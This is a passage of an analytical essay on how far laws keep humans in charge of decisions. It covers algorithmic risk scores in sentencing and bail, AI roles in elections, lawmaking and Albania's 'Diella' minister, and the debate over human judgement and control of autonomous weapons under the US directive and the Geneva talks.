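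Critics doubt that such warnings change much. A judge learns from them that the scores are doubtful but not how doubtful, so she cannot tell whether to discount a score of 8 slightly or ignore it. She cannot inspect the formula either. Even an open formula may not help much. In a survey of judges in Virginia, where the formula is public, only 29% called themselves "very familiar" with the tool they used. Loomis's own case supports the critics, because Horne cited the score when he ruled out probation, despite a warning in front of him that scores were not meant to determine whether an offender went to prison.

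The court accepted Horne's later statement that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. That may well be true, but nobody could test it, just as nobody could retrace Richeri's reasoning in Esquel. Justice Abrahamson, who joined the majority, would have required judges to discuss a tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She also admitted that the justices did not understand COMPAS. They had asked both lawyers how it worked, got few answers, and refused a brief from the company that made it. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

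### Newer rules on who sentences

Virginia's House Bill 1642, which became law on 2 April 2025, added a section to the Code of Virginia, *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool* (2025), that covers criminal decisions from pre-trial detention to parole. The judge or other official responsible must make each decision, and no decision may be made "without the involvement of a human decision-maker". Defendants may challenge a tool's recommendation in any way the law already permits. The section defines a tool to include any machine-based system or algorithm that turns data into predictions, so it seems to cover simple points-based scores as well as newer AI. The text was unchanged in June 2026.

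The bill's sponsor, Cliff Hayes, told WVTF (*State legislators wrestled with AI this session*, 2025) that he wanted to prevent "over-reliance" on AI. A bill summary from the legislation tracker Plural Policy (2025) includes a rule that a recommendation could not be the "sole basis" for a decision. The enacted section has no such wording. It bars a machine from issuing a sentence, but a judge could apparently adopt every recommendation and still comply.

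Some courts in Asia use software that recommends a sentence, not just a level of risk. In 2020, courts in the Malaysian states of Sabah and Sarawak began testing a system that proposes a penalty for drug possession or rape based on past cases. The judge may impose a different one.

Chinese courts already had national guidelines that give a starting point for common crimes and a percentage for each adjustment. Turning oneself in, for example, can usually reduce a sentence by up to 40%. Software can apply the guidelines, compare the result with similar cases and suggest a range. In some courts it also alerts the judge or a supervisor when a draft sentence falls far outside that range. A 2022 Supreme People's Court opinion still reserves the decision for the judge, but a judge who expects to have to explain every departure has a reason to stay within the range.

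### Judges often depart from the score

Virginia's judges began using risk scores in the early 2000s, about two decades before House Bill 1642. The state introduced the scores partly to keep low-risk, nonviolent offenders out of prison and jail. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) compared offenders just on either side of the cutoff for being recommended for diversion. These offenders are nearly identical, so a gap between their sentences is probably due to the recommendation. Those who just qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

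The scores influenced judges, but judges diverted fewer than half of the people recommended for diversion. Stevenson and Doleac also compared eligible and ineligible offenders before and after the change. Overall incarceration of nonviolent offenders did not fall, because longer sentences for those with high scores offset shorter ones for those with low scores. They found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

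Judges tended to depart from the tool's recommendations by being lenient with young defendants despite their high scores. The tool raised the likelihood of incarceration for young offenders by 4 percentage points relative to older ones, whereas full compliance would have raised it by 15. According to the published version of the study (2024), strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall but increased sentences for the young.

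Kentucky judges could already see defendants' risk levels when, in June 2011, the state began recommending against money bail for anyone rated low or moderate risk. Albright compared those cases with high-risk ones, where no such recommendation applied. Judges' use of lenient bail rose by about half in low- and moderate-risk cases. Some of the rise came from judges who had ignored the risk levels until the new law required them to look. Albright estimated that judges had already used the levels in about 80% of cases, and adjusted for this. The recommendation alone raised the use of lenient bail by 30 to 40% in cases near the cutoff between moderate and high risk.

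Lenient bail also rose by about 15 percentage points for people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Judges could tell that these people were low-risk without a computer. Albright argues that the recommendation made judges more lenient because they take less of the blame for a defendant's crime if they have followed official advice. Stevenson and Doleac suggest a similar explanation for Virginia, where sex offenders' average sentences fell even though the new recommendations could only lengthen them.

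### Whether departures help

Angelova and colleagues studied whether judges improve on a risk-scoring tool when they overrule it, using 37,855 bail cases heard by 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. Judges overrode the tool in 18% of cases, detaining 12% of the people it would have released and releasing 54% of those it would have detained.

Comparing judges with an algorithm is difficult because nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if released. The court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges released far more people than others, so the researchers could use the lenient judges' records to estimate how the people detained by strict judges would have behaved. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so that leniency alone would not make a judge look worse.

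At the same release rate, judges' decisions led to 2.4 percentage points more missed court dates and new arrests than the algorithm's would have. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had overruled it at random. The 10% who beat it seem to have made better use of facts that weren't included in the algorithm, such as mental health and drug use, while the weaker judges gave too much weight to things like an out-of-state address. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk people after hearing about an unrelated defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

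The only randomised trial so far took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, where the judge received the PSA's bail recommendation in about half of the cases. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,891 cases from the trial in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*. The judge disagreed with the recommendation in 30% of cases when it was not shown and in about 25% when it was. In most of the disagreements, the judge was more lenient than the recommendation.

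The researchers also could not observe how people given cash bail would have behaved without it. But because cases were assigned at random, the two halves of the trial contained, on average, equal numbers of people who would have behaved well if released on a promise to return. If the judge released more of these people in one half, fewer of them must have been given needless cash bail. The researchers could therefore compare the error rates in the two halves without knowing either rate, and they found no significant difference between the judge's decisions with and without the recommendations.

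The PSA by itself would have done worse than the judge. This need not contradict the finding of Angelova and colleagues, because a tool can be better than most judges at ranking defendants and still recommend detaining too many of them. In the cases where the judge did not see the PSA, it recommended cash bail about 37% of the time, and the judge imposed it 25% of the time. Many of the tool's errors were unnecessary recommendations of cash bail, which a more lenient threshold would have reduced. Angelova and colleagues removed such differences by holding the release rate fixed.

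Later work has found few large or lasting effects. When a large Texas county adopted risk assessment overnight, pre-trial detention fell by 8.5%, but the effect disappeared within about two months. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have so far had "at most modest effects" on bail and sentencing, and they find no sign that judges use them as a shortcut.

These findings give little support to the fear that judges will obey a machine blindly. The fear can't be dismissed entirely, because in Kentucky a recommendation changed many decisions without giving judges any new information. The tools in these studies also gave judges little more than a few numbers and a suggested action. None drafted a reasoned sentence for the judge to sign, which might be harder to resist.

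Whether a departure is a mistake depends on what the decision is for. If the law tells a bail judge to consider only the risk of flight and new crime, overrides that increase both are errors. A sentencing judge who spares a 19-year-old with a high score may be doing what people want from a human judge. But Virginia's judges were also more lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with black defendants who had the same scores. Making the scores binding would have ended both this selective leniency and the leniency towards the young. It would probably not have narrowed the racial gap in sentences, because black defendants had higher scores.

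## Lawmaking, voting and public office

Constitutions and election laws set out who may vote, stand for election or hold office. Only a human being can meet the conditions, so these laws exclude machines without mentioning them. They rarely regulate how voters or legislators reach a decision, as Virginia's law on risk scores does for judges.

### Who may take part

A member of the US House of Representatives must be at least 25, have been a citizen for seven years and live in the state she represents. Officials can easily check a candidate's age and citizenship. But, like Delaware's rule on company directors, these requirements don't restrict how she decides once she is in office. She may vote for a bill because her party told her to, or because a chatbot recommended it. Courts seldom examine her reasons. In England, the Bill of Rights of 1689 forbids courts to question proceedings in Parliament,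 so no judge could annul a statute on the grounds the Esquel judges used to annul Richeri's ruling.

Voters have even more freedom. They don't have to explain their choice, the secret ballot prevents anyone from checking whose advice they took, and their vote is valid even if that advice was poor. Chatbots can give poor voting advice. Before the Dutch election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority gave four chatbots the profiles of imaginary voters whose views matched particular parties. In more than half of the cases, the chatbots' first choice was either the far-right PVV or the left-wing GroenLinks–PvdA.

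### Candidates who promised to follow a machine

In 2024 Victor Miller, a librarian, ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, on a promise to let a chatbot govern. He had built the chatbot and named it VIC, for Virtual Integrated Citizen. He pledged to serve as its "meat avatar" (Thier, 2024, *The rise and fall of America's AI mayoral candidate*). According to StateScoop, his duties would have included signing the paperwork to make VIC's policies official.

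The Laramie County clerk said in *Cheyenne mayoral candidate Victor Miller* that no AI candidate was running. Wyoming law allows only qualified electors to stand, so the ballot carried the name of Miller, who was one. GZERO Media's *The AI who lost an election* reports that he won 327 of 11,036 votes in the August primary and came fourth of six, with the top two advancing. He then launched a group called the Rational Governance Alliance.

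If Miller had won, he would have met every legal condition while VIC made the decisions. He would have been a nominal decider, someone who signs without having judged the matter. His plan was at least honest, since he announced it in advance, and he could have stopped following VIC's decisions whenever he liked.

"AI Steve", an avatar of the businessman Steve Endacott, had a more modest role in Britain's general election that July. It discussed policy with voters in Brighton Pavilion and collected their suggestions. Endacott himself would have been the MP, and he promised to vote in Parliament as a panel of local people instructed, even when he disagreed. He finished last with 179 votes.

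Politicians in office can take advice from AI without asking voters. In August 2025 Ulf Kristersson, then Sweden's prime minister, said he often asked ChatGPT for a second opinion. The computer scientist Virginia Dignum objected that Swedes hadn't voted for ChatGPT. They hadn't voted for his human advisers either, so her objection is strongest if a leader stops checking the AI's answers, and voters have no way to find out whether that has happened.

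### Albania's AI "minister"

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would join his cabinet and make public tenders "100% incorruptible". Diella had begun that January as a chatbot that helped people use the government's online services.

Diella is not legally a minister. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) explains that the constitution requires every member of the Council of Ministers to be a natural person. The president's decree approving the 16-member cabinet left Diella out and made Prime Minister Edi Rama responsible for the "establishment and functioning of the virtual minister". When journalists asked about the constitution, the president stopped short of calling the role a ministerial post, according to CP24's *Albania's leader appoints AI-generated minister to tackle corruption* (2025).

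Rama's government nevertheless had the avatar address parliament. Semini (2025), in *Albania’s AI-generated minister addresses parliament*, quotes its argument that the constitution "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood". In the same speech, Diella acknowledged having no citizenship. That is a problem because the constitution requires ministers to be eligible for parliament, and only citizens are eligible. The opposition boycotted the vote on the cabinet's programme, which passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat chamber. Opposition leader Sali Berisha said his party would take the decree to the Constitutional Court, according to Periskopi's *Berisha sends “Dielle” to Constitutional*.

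Critics also objected that nobody would be accountable for the machine's decisions. The decree partly addresses this by naming Rama, but it also puts him in charge of a system he presented as a way to end political influence over contracts.

Events since then have made that cure look less reliable, since the people who write and maintain a program may still be open to bribes. Prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency that built Diella of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that the agency's director and deputy director face charges, though prosecutors had indicted nobody by August 2026, and Diella's own development was not among the suspect tenders.

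The actor Anila Bisha, who lent Diella her face and voice, has asked the administrative court in Tirana to suspend it as a minister. She says her contract covered only the online assistant, according to the Tirana Times. The government denies misusing her likeness.

By November 2026, when he presented a new model of centralised purchasing, Rama was instead promising that technology would support every step but that humans would still make the decisions, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*. Work on the new procurement system was only about to start. Diella is meant to gather information about bidders from more than 40 public registers and to oversee technical specifications, spending limits and the evaluation of bids. Kokonozi (2026) reports in *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* that a second assistant, Gjoni, will soon join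 it.

This is decision support, but it could still determine who wins. For example, if a specification for snowploughs requires an engine that only one firm sells, that firm has effectively won before any official compares the bids.

### Laws against AI personhood

Several American states have tried to exclude machines broadly by denying them legal personhood, the capacity to hold rights and duties. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts such bills in 12 states since 2022. Idaho's came first, before the release of ChatGPT, and its supporters worried mainly about rights for animals and nature. Recent bills target AI directly. Some sponsors fear that companies could escape liability by blaming an artificial "person", while Thaddeus Claggett, the sponsor in Ohio, argues that only humans are made in the image of God.

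| State | What the measure does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Denies personhood to AI, animals, objects and environmental entities | Law since 2022 |
| North Dakota | Denies AI personhood | Law since 2023 |
| Utah | Denies personhood to AI, as well as to land, water, plants and animals | Law since 2024 |
| Tennessee | Excludes AI from the terms "human being", "life" and "natural person" | Law since 2026 |
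| Oklahoma | Denies AI personhood | Passed the House 94–2 in March 2026, but not law by September |
| Missouri | Declares AI non-sentient and bars it from personhood and marriage | Introduced, but not law by September 2026 |
| Ohio | Declares AI non-sentient and bars it from marriage, property and corporate office | Pending, with little time left |
| Wisconsin | Similar to Ohio's | Did not become law |
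| Kentucky | Denies AI personhood and its use as a shield from criminal liability | Proposed in September 2026 |

Ohio legislators are unlikely to pass any AI regulation before their December deadline, according to *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends* (Trau, 2026).

These laws change little for now, because no American court treats AI as a person. As AI Frontiers points out, their main effect is to prevent judges from doing so in the future. They still allow a company, which is a legal person, to operate through AI agents, which are not. A later legislature can repeal these laws, though few politicians may want to campaign for AI rights. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) therefore overstates its objection that every such law closes the question "permanently".

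Granting or banning legal personhood does not settle who may vote. Companies are legal persons that own property and sign contracts, yet they have no vote in almost any public election. A rare exception shows the risk of giving them one. When Newark, Delaware, let property-owning companies vote in a 2018 referendum, one man who controlled many of them cast 31 votes. AI voters could be created even more easily, because copying a program takes seconds, while registering a company requires a form and a fee. AI Frontiers accepts that a single firm could create enormous numbers of digital voters, and suggests that a narrow ban on AI voting would address the danger better than a ban on every kind of legal status. A narrow ban would also leave legislators free to let an AI agent hold money from which people it harms could claim damages.

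The article is less convincing when it suggests that voting might teach AI agents civic norms. Even if it did, citizens would no longer be equal if a company could double the electorate overnight by creating more agents.

### Laws that a machine drafts

Eligibility rules also do not determine who writes the law. In October 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance that stopped the city from charging residents to replace stolen water meters. Councillor Ramiro Rosário had given ChatGPT a 49-word prompt and submitted the resulting text unchanged. He told his 35 colleagues only after the ordinance had taken effect that November. The council's president at first called this a dangerous precedent but later accepted that others would do the same.

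According to Rosário, ChatGPT also supplied ideas he hadn't thought of. One was a 30-day deadline for the city to replace a meter, after which the household would owe nothing for water. The councillors enacted this policy choice about who bears the cost of a slow repair, although no person had proposed it.

In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates' cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office, which would use AI to connect the country's laws with court judgments and data on public services, track the laws' effects and suggest amendments. Officials expected to make laws up to 70% faster. That June Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the prime minister, announced that a "National AI System" would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026. An advisory member has no vote, so ministers still formally make the decisions.

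The argument from self-government applies less strongly in the Emirates than in Brazil, because hereditary rulers control the federal government and the 40-member national council, half of which they appoint, can only advise. Speed is a more practical concern, since a business or charity that might once have had months to spot a flaw in a draft would have weeks. A system that proposes most amendments also determines which problems ministers consider.

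### A proxy that votes as its owner would

In a 2018 talk, César Hidalgo, a physicist who studies economies and collective decisions, proposed an *augmented democracy* in which each citizen would have a digital agent that learned her views and voted for her on every bill. She would choose the agent from an open market, decide what data it could use, and either approve its votes or let it vote on its own. Hidalgo thinks direct democracy fails because nobody has time to study thousands of bills, and that software could study them instead.

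Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large Language Models as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, tested how well language models could predict people's choices on 67 policy proposals from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. They trained the models on some of the participants' choices and had them predict the rest. The models were right 69 to 76% of the time. At 75% accuracy, such a proxy voting on 200 bills a year would cast 50 votes that the voter would have cast the other way.

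Some of those errors may come from the nurse herself. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park and colleagues (2024) built models of 1,052 Americans from two-hour interviews. The models matched about 69% of the people's answers to a standard social survey, but the people themselves matched only about 81% of their own answers when they retook it two weeks later. Newer models can probably predict better, but no model can match both answers when a person gives two conflicting ones.

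Many errors would cancel out in the count. If 60% of voters favour a bill and every proxy is right 75% of the time, the recorded support is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25, or 55%, and the bill still passes. Errors that mostly favour one side do more harm. If only 45% of voters favour a bill, but the proxies of 15% of its opponents mistakenly vote for it, recorded support rises to about 53% and the bill passes even though most voters oppose it. The Dutch test of chatbots found this kind of bias, and most proxies would probably run on models from a handful of companies, so many could share the same bias.

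Unequal accuracy would also undermine equality between voters. A proxy that is right with probability *a* adds, on average, 2*a* − 1 votes to the side its owner favours. That is 0.6 of a vote at 80% accuracy and 0.3 at 65%, so one citizen would have twice the influence of another although each had one proxy. The Brazilian models predicted liberals and people with a college education better than others.

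Better models could remove both problems. If the nurse's proxy always voted as she would have, Hidalgo's supporters could say that she had lost nothing and saved a lot of time, and that her member of parliament represents her far less faithfully. In the Brazilian study, the models predicted people's choices better than the assumption that they would back every proposal from the candidate on their side of politics.

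But how people vote depends partly on the debate beforehand. The nurse might oppose a new road until a neighbour tells her how long an ambulance took to reach him. A proxy that relied on her old views would still vote against the road. If the proxy instead simulated how arguments might change her mind, someone would have to choose the arguments, and that choice could decide the result. Her right to override the proxy wouldn't help much either, since she adopted it to avoid reading the bills. Proxies would be safer as detailed opinion polls, which legislators could use to learn when their constituents disagree with them.

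In some places, the law already excludes software from acting as a voter's proxy. In Britain, for example, a voter may appoint someone to vote for her, but that person must also be eligible to vote. She can still ask a program how she would want to vote and copy its answer onto a postal ballot.

### Authorship, debate or the vote

Drafting is the part of lawmaking that least needs a human. Professional drafters write most government bills, and lobbyists write many others. In 2019, USA Today, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity found that American state legislators had introduced more than 10,000 bills copied largely from interest groups' model bills over eight years, and that more than 2,100 of them had become law. If legislators can adopt a text written by a lobbyist, it is hard to see why they could never adopt one written by a computer program, provided they know what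 is in it.

The final vote is different because the argument from self-government applies to it directly. The argument also applies to a citizen's vote, although a citizen, unlike a legislator, votes only on her own behalf and is free to vote carelessly.

Debate is harder to reserve for humans, and legislators often neglect it already. Many miss the debate and then vote as their party instructs. But debate gives opponents a chance to find flaws in a text and obliges someone to defend it in public. In Porto Alegre, a councillor could have asked whether 30 days was long enough to replace a water meter, even without knowing where the deadline came from.

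## Lethal force and human judgement over weapons

A ship's crew may have only seconds to stop a missile, so a rule that keeps humans in control of lethal force has to specify when a person must exercise judgement. This could be when someone switches the weapon on, when a person or machine selects the target, or when the weapon fires. There are three competing phrasings of the rule, and none clearly requires a human to approve each strike.

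### "Control" and "judgement"

Campaigners for a treaty want "meaningful human control" over weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that people can be meaningfully responsible for a weapon only if they have such control. In another statement, the group says a key component of this control is an adequate understanding of a system's effects in the place where it will operate. No treaty defines the phrase, and people who want humans in control disagree about how much control to require. Peter Asaro wants a person involved in every engagement. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, asks for less. According to the transcript in United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), its delegate said that those laws require people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack,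 but do not necessarily require direct control over the weapon. An officer might meet that requirement by restricting the weapon to an empty stretch of sea and a 20-minute limit, and then have no further contact with it.

The American standard comes from Directive 3000.09, which the U.S. Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The revised directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires engineers to design weapons that "allow" the people in charge of them to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. This wording leaves room for interpretation. "Allow" concerns what the weapon makes possible, not what an officer does with it. "Appropriate levels" sets no minimum. Judgement, unlike control, can end before the weapon is launched, and the use of force can mean a whole operation or a single shot.

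The third phrase comes from Geneva, where a group of experts from states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has been working on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). The group's draft of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to ensure that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law. This phrase restores the word "control", but the amount of control required varies with the context.

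| Stage | Meaningful human control | Appropriate levels of human judgment (US) | Context-appropriate human judgement and control (Geneva draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | Someone understands what the weapon is likely to do there | Someone uses a tested weapon with appropriate care and within the laws of war | A human assesses the legal obligations and sets limits on the operation |
| Target selection | Asaro wants a human judgement; the ICRC accepts limits set beforehand | The weapon may select, usually after senior officials have approved the design | The weapon may select within the limits |
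| Engagement | Same disagreement | No approval needed, but the weapon must stop or ask if it cannot keep to the intended time and area | No approval needed, but someone must be able to deactivate the weapon in time, or it must disable itself |

In 2026 much of the argument in Geneva was about word order. By September the chair had changed "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement". Israel welcomed the change because it thought the old order suggested ongoing human control, whereas a person might exercise judgement through the system's design, the mission plan or the decision to activate. Britain argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls that keep armed forces within the law. In *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Human Rights Watch's delegate asked states to link "human" to both words. The request was reasonable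 because, under the new order, a government could count software that keeps a drone inside a boundary as control.

The United States had wanted to go further. In March, its delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to the peace organisation WILPF. Good faith does not guarantee human control, because an officer can act in good faith while using a weapon that nobody can stop.

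### What the Geneva text contains

The expert group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The group defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other components that together can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The legal scholar Aurel Sari discusses this definition in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026).

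A definition of autonomous weapons needs to distinguish choosing a target from describing one. In a transcript published by the United Nations, the chair distinguished between a particular formation that officers have identified themselves and a class of targets from which the machine selects what to attack. A weapon that attacks any tank of a certain model is autonomous even though a human chose the model. The US directive makes the same distinction, with almost the same example.

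The December draft listed measures that states should take to secure judgement and control:

- A responsible chain of command operates the weapon, and a human assesses the legal obligations, especially those that bear on how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets.
- The people responsible limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements the weapon can undertake by itself, so that they can anticipate and control its effects.
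- The weapon cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, for instance by learning as it goes.
- Someone can deactivate the weapon in time, or it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.
- The weapon stays within a defined perimeter and attacks only military objects.

The draft sets no numerical values for these limits. A weapon that hunts radars for an hour in ten square kilometres of desert has far less to decide than the same weapon operating over a province for a week, but the draft has no threshold that separates the two. It relies instead on a general prohibition on using any such weapon whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires.

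States also disagree about whether they must take all of these measures. The ICRC regards them as a minimum that applies to every autonomous weapon, though the details will differ. Canada does not regard them as existing or cumulative obligations. Bangladesh complained that wording such as "can limit" risked turning safeguards into options. The chair had dropped the limit on the number of engagements in a revision. The ICRC and several states wanted it back because it gives a commander something concrete to set.

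Diplomats cut more from the text on the last day of the talks. *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), the Indian news agency IANS's summary of a Washington Post investigation, reports that American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the document behind closed doors. They removed requirements that the weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" way and that users take ethics into account. They also removed a requirement that humans review AI-identified military targets before an attack, which was the closest the text came to putting a person between the selection of a target and the attack on it. According to Human Rights Watch, the text also lost references to explainability, traceability, and the design and development of the weapons.

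The requirement of control and human judgement remained in the text. The clause on mission parameters apparently did too, because Turkey put its interpretation of it on record that evening. Turkey said that the clause lets a weapon navigate and protect itself within parameters that a person authorised earlier, and that nothing in the text requires constant direct human control.

### Why the US directive does not reserve each strike

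The directive permits autonomous weapons and sets out how to get one approved. Two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a weapon before formal development, and the vice chairman and two under secretaries must approve it again before the armed forces field it. They check, among other things, that the design allows appropriate human judgement, that it accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have reviewed it.

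Under the directive, a person chooses every target of a *semi-autonomous* weapon. The operator selects individual targets or a specific group, and the machine may then track them, prioritize them and time the shot. But nothing obliges the Pentagon to prefer such weapons, which are just exempt from the senior review. The directive reserves for people the authority to approve building and fielding an autonomous weapon, and the decision to use it.

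Several kinds of autonomous weapon are also exempt from the senior review, including supervised systems that defend ships and bases. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need", but the general requirement to allow human judgement still applies. The directive does not cover mines, which explode with no operator present. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the revised version for keeping the waiver and leaving key terms ambiguous. The ambiguity probably helps the Pentagon, since one phrase has to cover both a missile interceptor and a drone that hunts tanks.

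### A ship, a lost link and a swarm

The supervised defence of a ship is the easiest case under the American rules, which exempt it from senior review. The exemption covers systems that defend a crewed vessel against attacks that come too fast or in too great a number, provided the systems target "materiel", or equipment. An operator must be able to intervene before the damage becomes unacceptable. In Geneva, Singapore doubted that an operator could do so when a threat arrives within seconds. It was objecting to a proposal that humans remain able to act on their judgement throughout a system's operation, a requirement it thought contradicted the notion of autonomy.

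Singapore was right about the first missile, but supervision is still useful afterwards, because an operator who sees the system turn towards a friendly helicopter may have time to switch it off. The Geneva measures suit such a system well because it guards a small area against a narrow type of target. It would not meet Asaro's standard of meaningful human control but could meet the ICRC's. Navies are unlikely to accept a standard that would make them give up their existing defences.

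A *loitering munition* is a harder case. It is a drone with a warhead that circles an area until it finds a target to dive at. Suppose an operator sends one to look for mobile radars, and the enemy jams her radio link ten minutes later.

Under the directive, if the operator had picked out one vehicle before losing contact, the munition resembles a "fire and forget" missile, which counts as semi-autonomous, and it may strike. If she had not, and the munition now selects a radar itself, it is acting as an autonomous weapon. A design with that fallback needs senior review even if it normally waits for an operator. After losing the link, the munition must stop or get new instructions only if it cannot complete the attack within the intended time and area. In that case it must stop, because it cannot receive instructions without a link.

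Under the Geneva draft, too, a munition that nobody can recall might comply by self-destructing after half an hour, because the draft required timely deactivation "and/or" a way for the weapon to disable itself. The time limit matters because the operator's judgement goes out of date. If a family parks beside the radar after the link fails, only the munition could detect them. The proposal that worried Singapore seems to require the munition to break off its attack as soon as it loses contact. That would protect the family, but an enemy could then defeat the weapon by jamming the link.

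It is hard to say what the weapon is in a drone swarm. Suppose 40 drones are looking for artillery. One spots a gun, another confirms it and a third attacks, and they swap these roles as the enemy shoots some of them down. Sari points out that the combination of components forming the weapon keeps changing in such a network, and may be impossible to determine in advance. Earlier Geneva drafts covered only "functionally integrated" components, which he thinks are normally designed to work together. The chair believed that the new wording, "operating together", meant the same. Sari doubts it, and suggests that governments might now have to carry out legal reviews of sensors that are not weapons, because they could supply a weapon with a target.

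The uncertainty also weakens the limits. If a commander allows five engagements per weapon, the swarm may make five attacks if it counts as one weapon and 200 if it counts as 40. It is also unclear whether drones that reassign targets among themselves have "significantly" changed their mission. The directive is clearer on this case but more permissive. If the operator has identified a particular artillery battery, she has chosen a specific target group, so the swarm doesn't need senior review even if the drones work out which gun each will hit. If she has only told them to attack artillery, the swarm does need review, but in both cases one human decision may cover dozens of deaths.

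### Weapons that target people

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a complete legal ban on autonomous weapons that a person's presence, proximity or contact would trigger, or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not seriously endanger civilians, the wounded and soldiers trying to surrender. It is also concerned that police forces might adopt them, although human rights law allows police to use force only as a last resort, and that armed groups and criminals might acquire them.

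It would also restrict the remaining weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. Other objects become lawful targets only because of how someone is using them. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to carrying ordinary passengers. A machine that had marked the bus as a target might strike it after the soldiers had left. The December draft contained a similar restriction, but later versions dropped it.

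Even under this ban, a machine could select a tank or warship as a target and kill its crew without a human deciding to. The dignity argument gives little reason to treat a soldier in a tank differently from one beside it. The practical reasons justify the distinction better, because a machine can probably recognise a tank more reliably than an attempt to surrender.

Russia opposes any new prohibition. At a preparatory meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, its delegate said that international law already applies in full to weapons that use AI, and that he saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. He called human control important but wanted each state to choose its form. This position has some merit, because the laws of war already forbid attacks on civilians, indiscriminate weapons and disproportionate harm, whether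 a person or a machine aims the weapon, and they place the duty to comply on people and states. But they do not specify how much of the decision a person may leave to a machine. Austria warned of a "myriad of national approaches" if governments answer that question separately.

The same Russian delegate went further and argued that autonomous weapons can significantly reduce the harm done in war. Christof Heyns's example of a robot that can risk holding its fire shows how that might work. If machines do come to comply with the law better than soldiers do, the ICRC will have less reason to worry about surrender, and a ban could lead to civilian deaths. The risks from police forces and armed groups would remain, because a weapon that can recognise a surrender would still be useful to someone who intends to ignore it.

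Russia and the United States struck out the requirements that these weapons be predictable and reliable, and traceability disappeared in the same revision. This is odd, because anyone who argues that the weapons will obey the law needs to show how they behave and be able to find out why they went wrong. The two governments may have thought existing law covered the point, but neither answered the Washington Post's questions.

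### The November conference

By 4 September more than 70 states supported using the expert group's text as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A year earlier, 42 had joined a similar statement. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch judged even the weakened report a sufficient foundation. But the convention's members generally decide by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. Russia wanted the experts to keep meeting as a forum for discussion. Turkey did not want their work to become the basis of a binding treaty. Austria replied that another mandate for discussion would not resolve any of the issues the experts had left open.

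The members met again in November for their review conference. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reports that the convention's 128 parties could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a legally binding ban. On 21 November they did agree to start developing international rules. According to the Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), experts have two years to draw up a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. Supporters of a treaty got a shorter timetable than the five-year path to a nonbinding agreement that the United States had proposed, but the states that oppose a treaty can still block it at the end.

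### Rewriting the American rule

The American government was also revising its own policy while its diplomats were cutting the Geneva text. In June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum giving the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. By late September the Pentagon had not released a new version.

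The 2023 directive contains much of what the American delegation would not accept in Geneva. It requires engineers to use technologies that relevant personnel can audit and explain, and it applies ethical principles that require the military's AI to be "traceable" and "reliable". The government may object only to having other countries hold it to these standards, or it may also intend to drop them at home.

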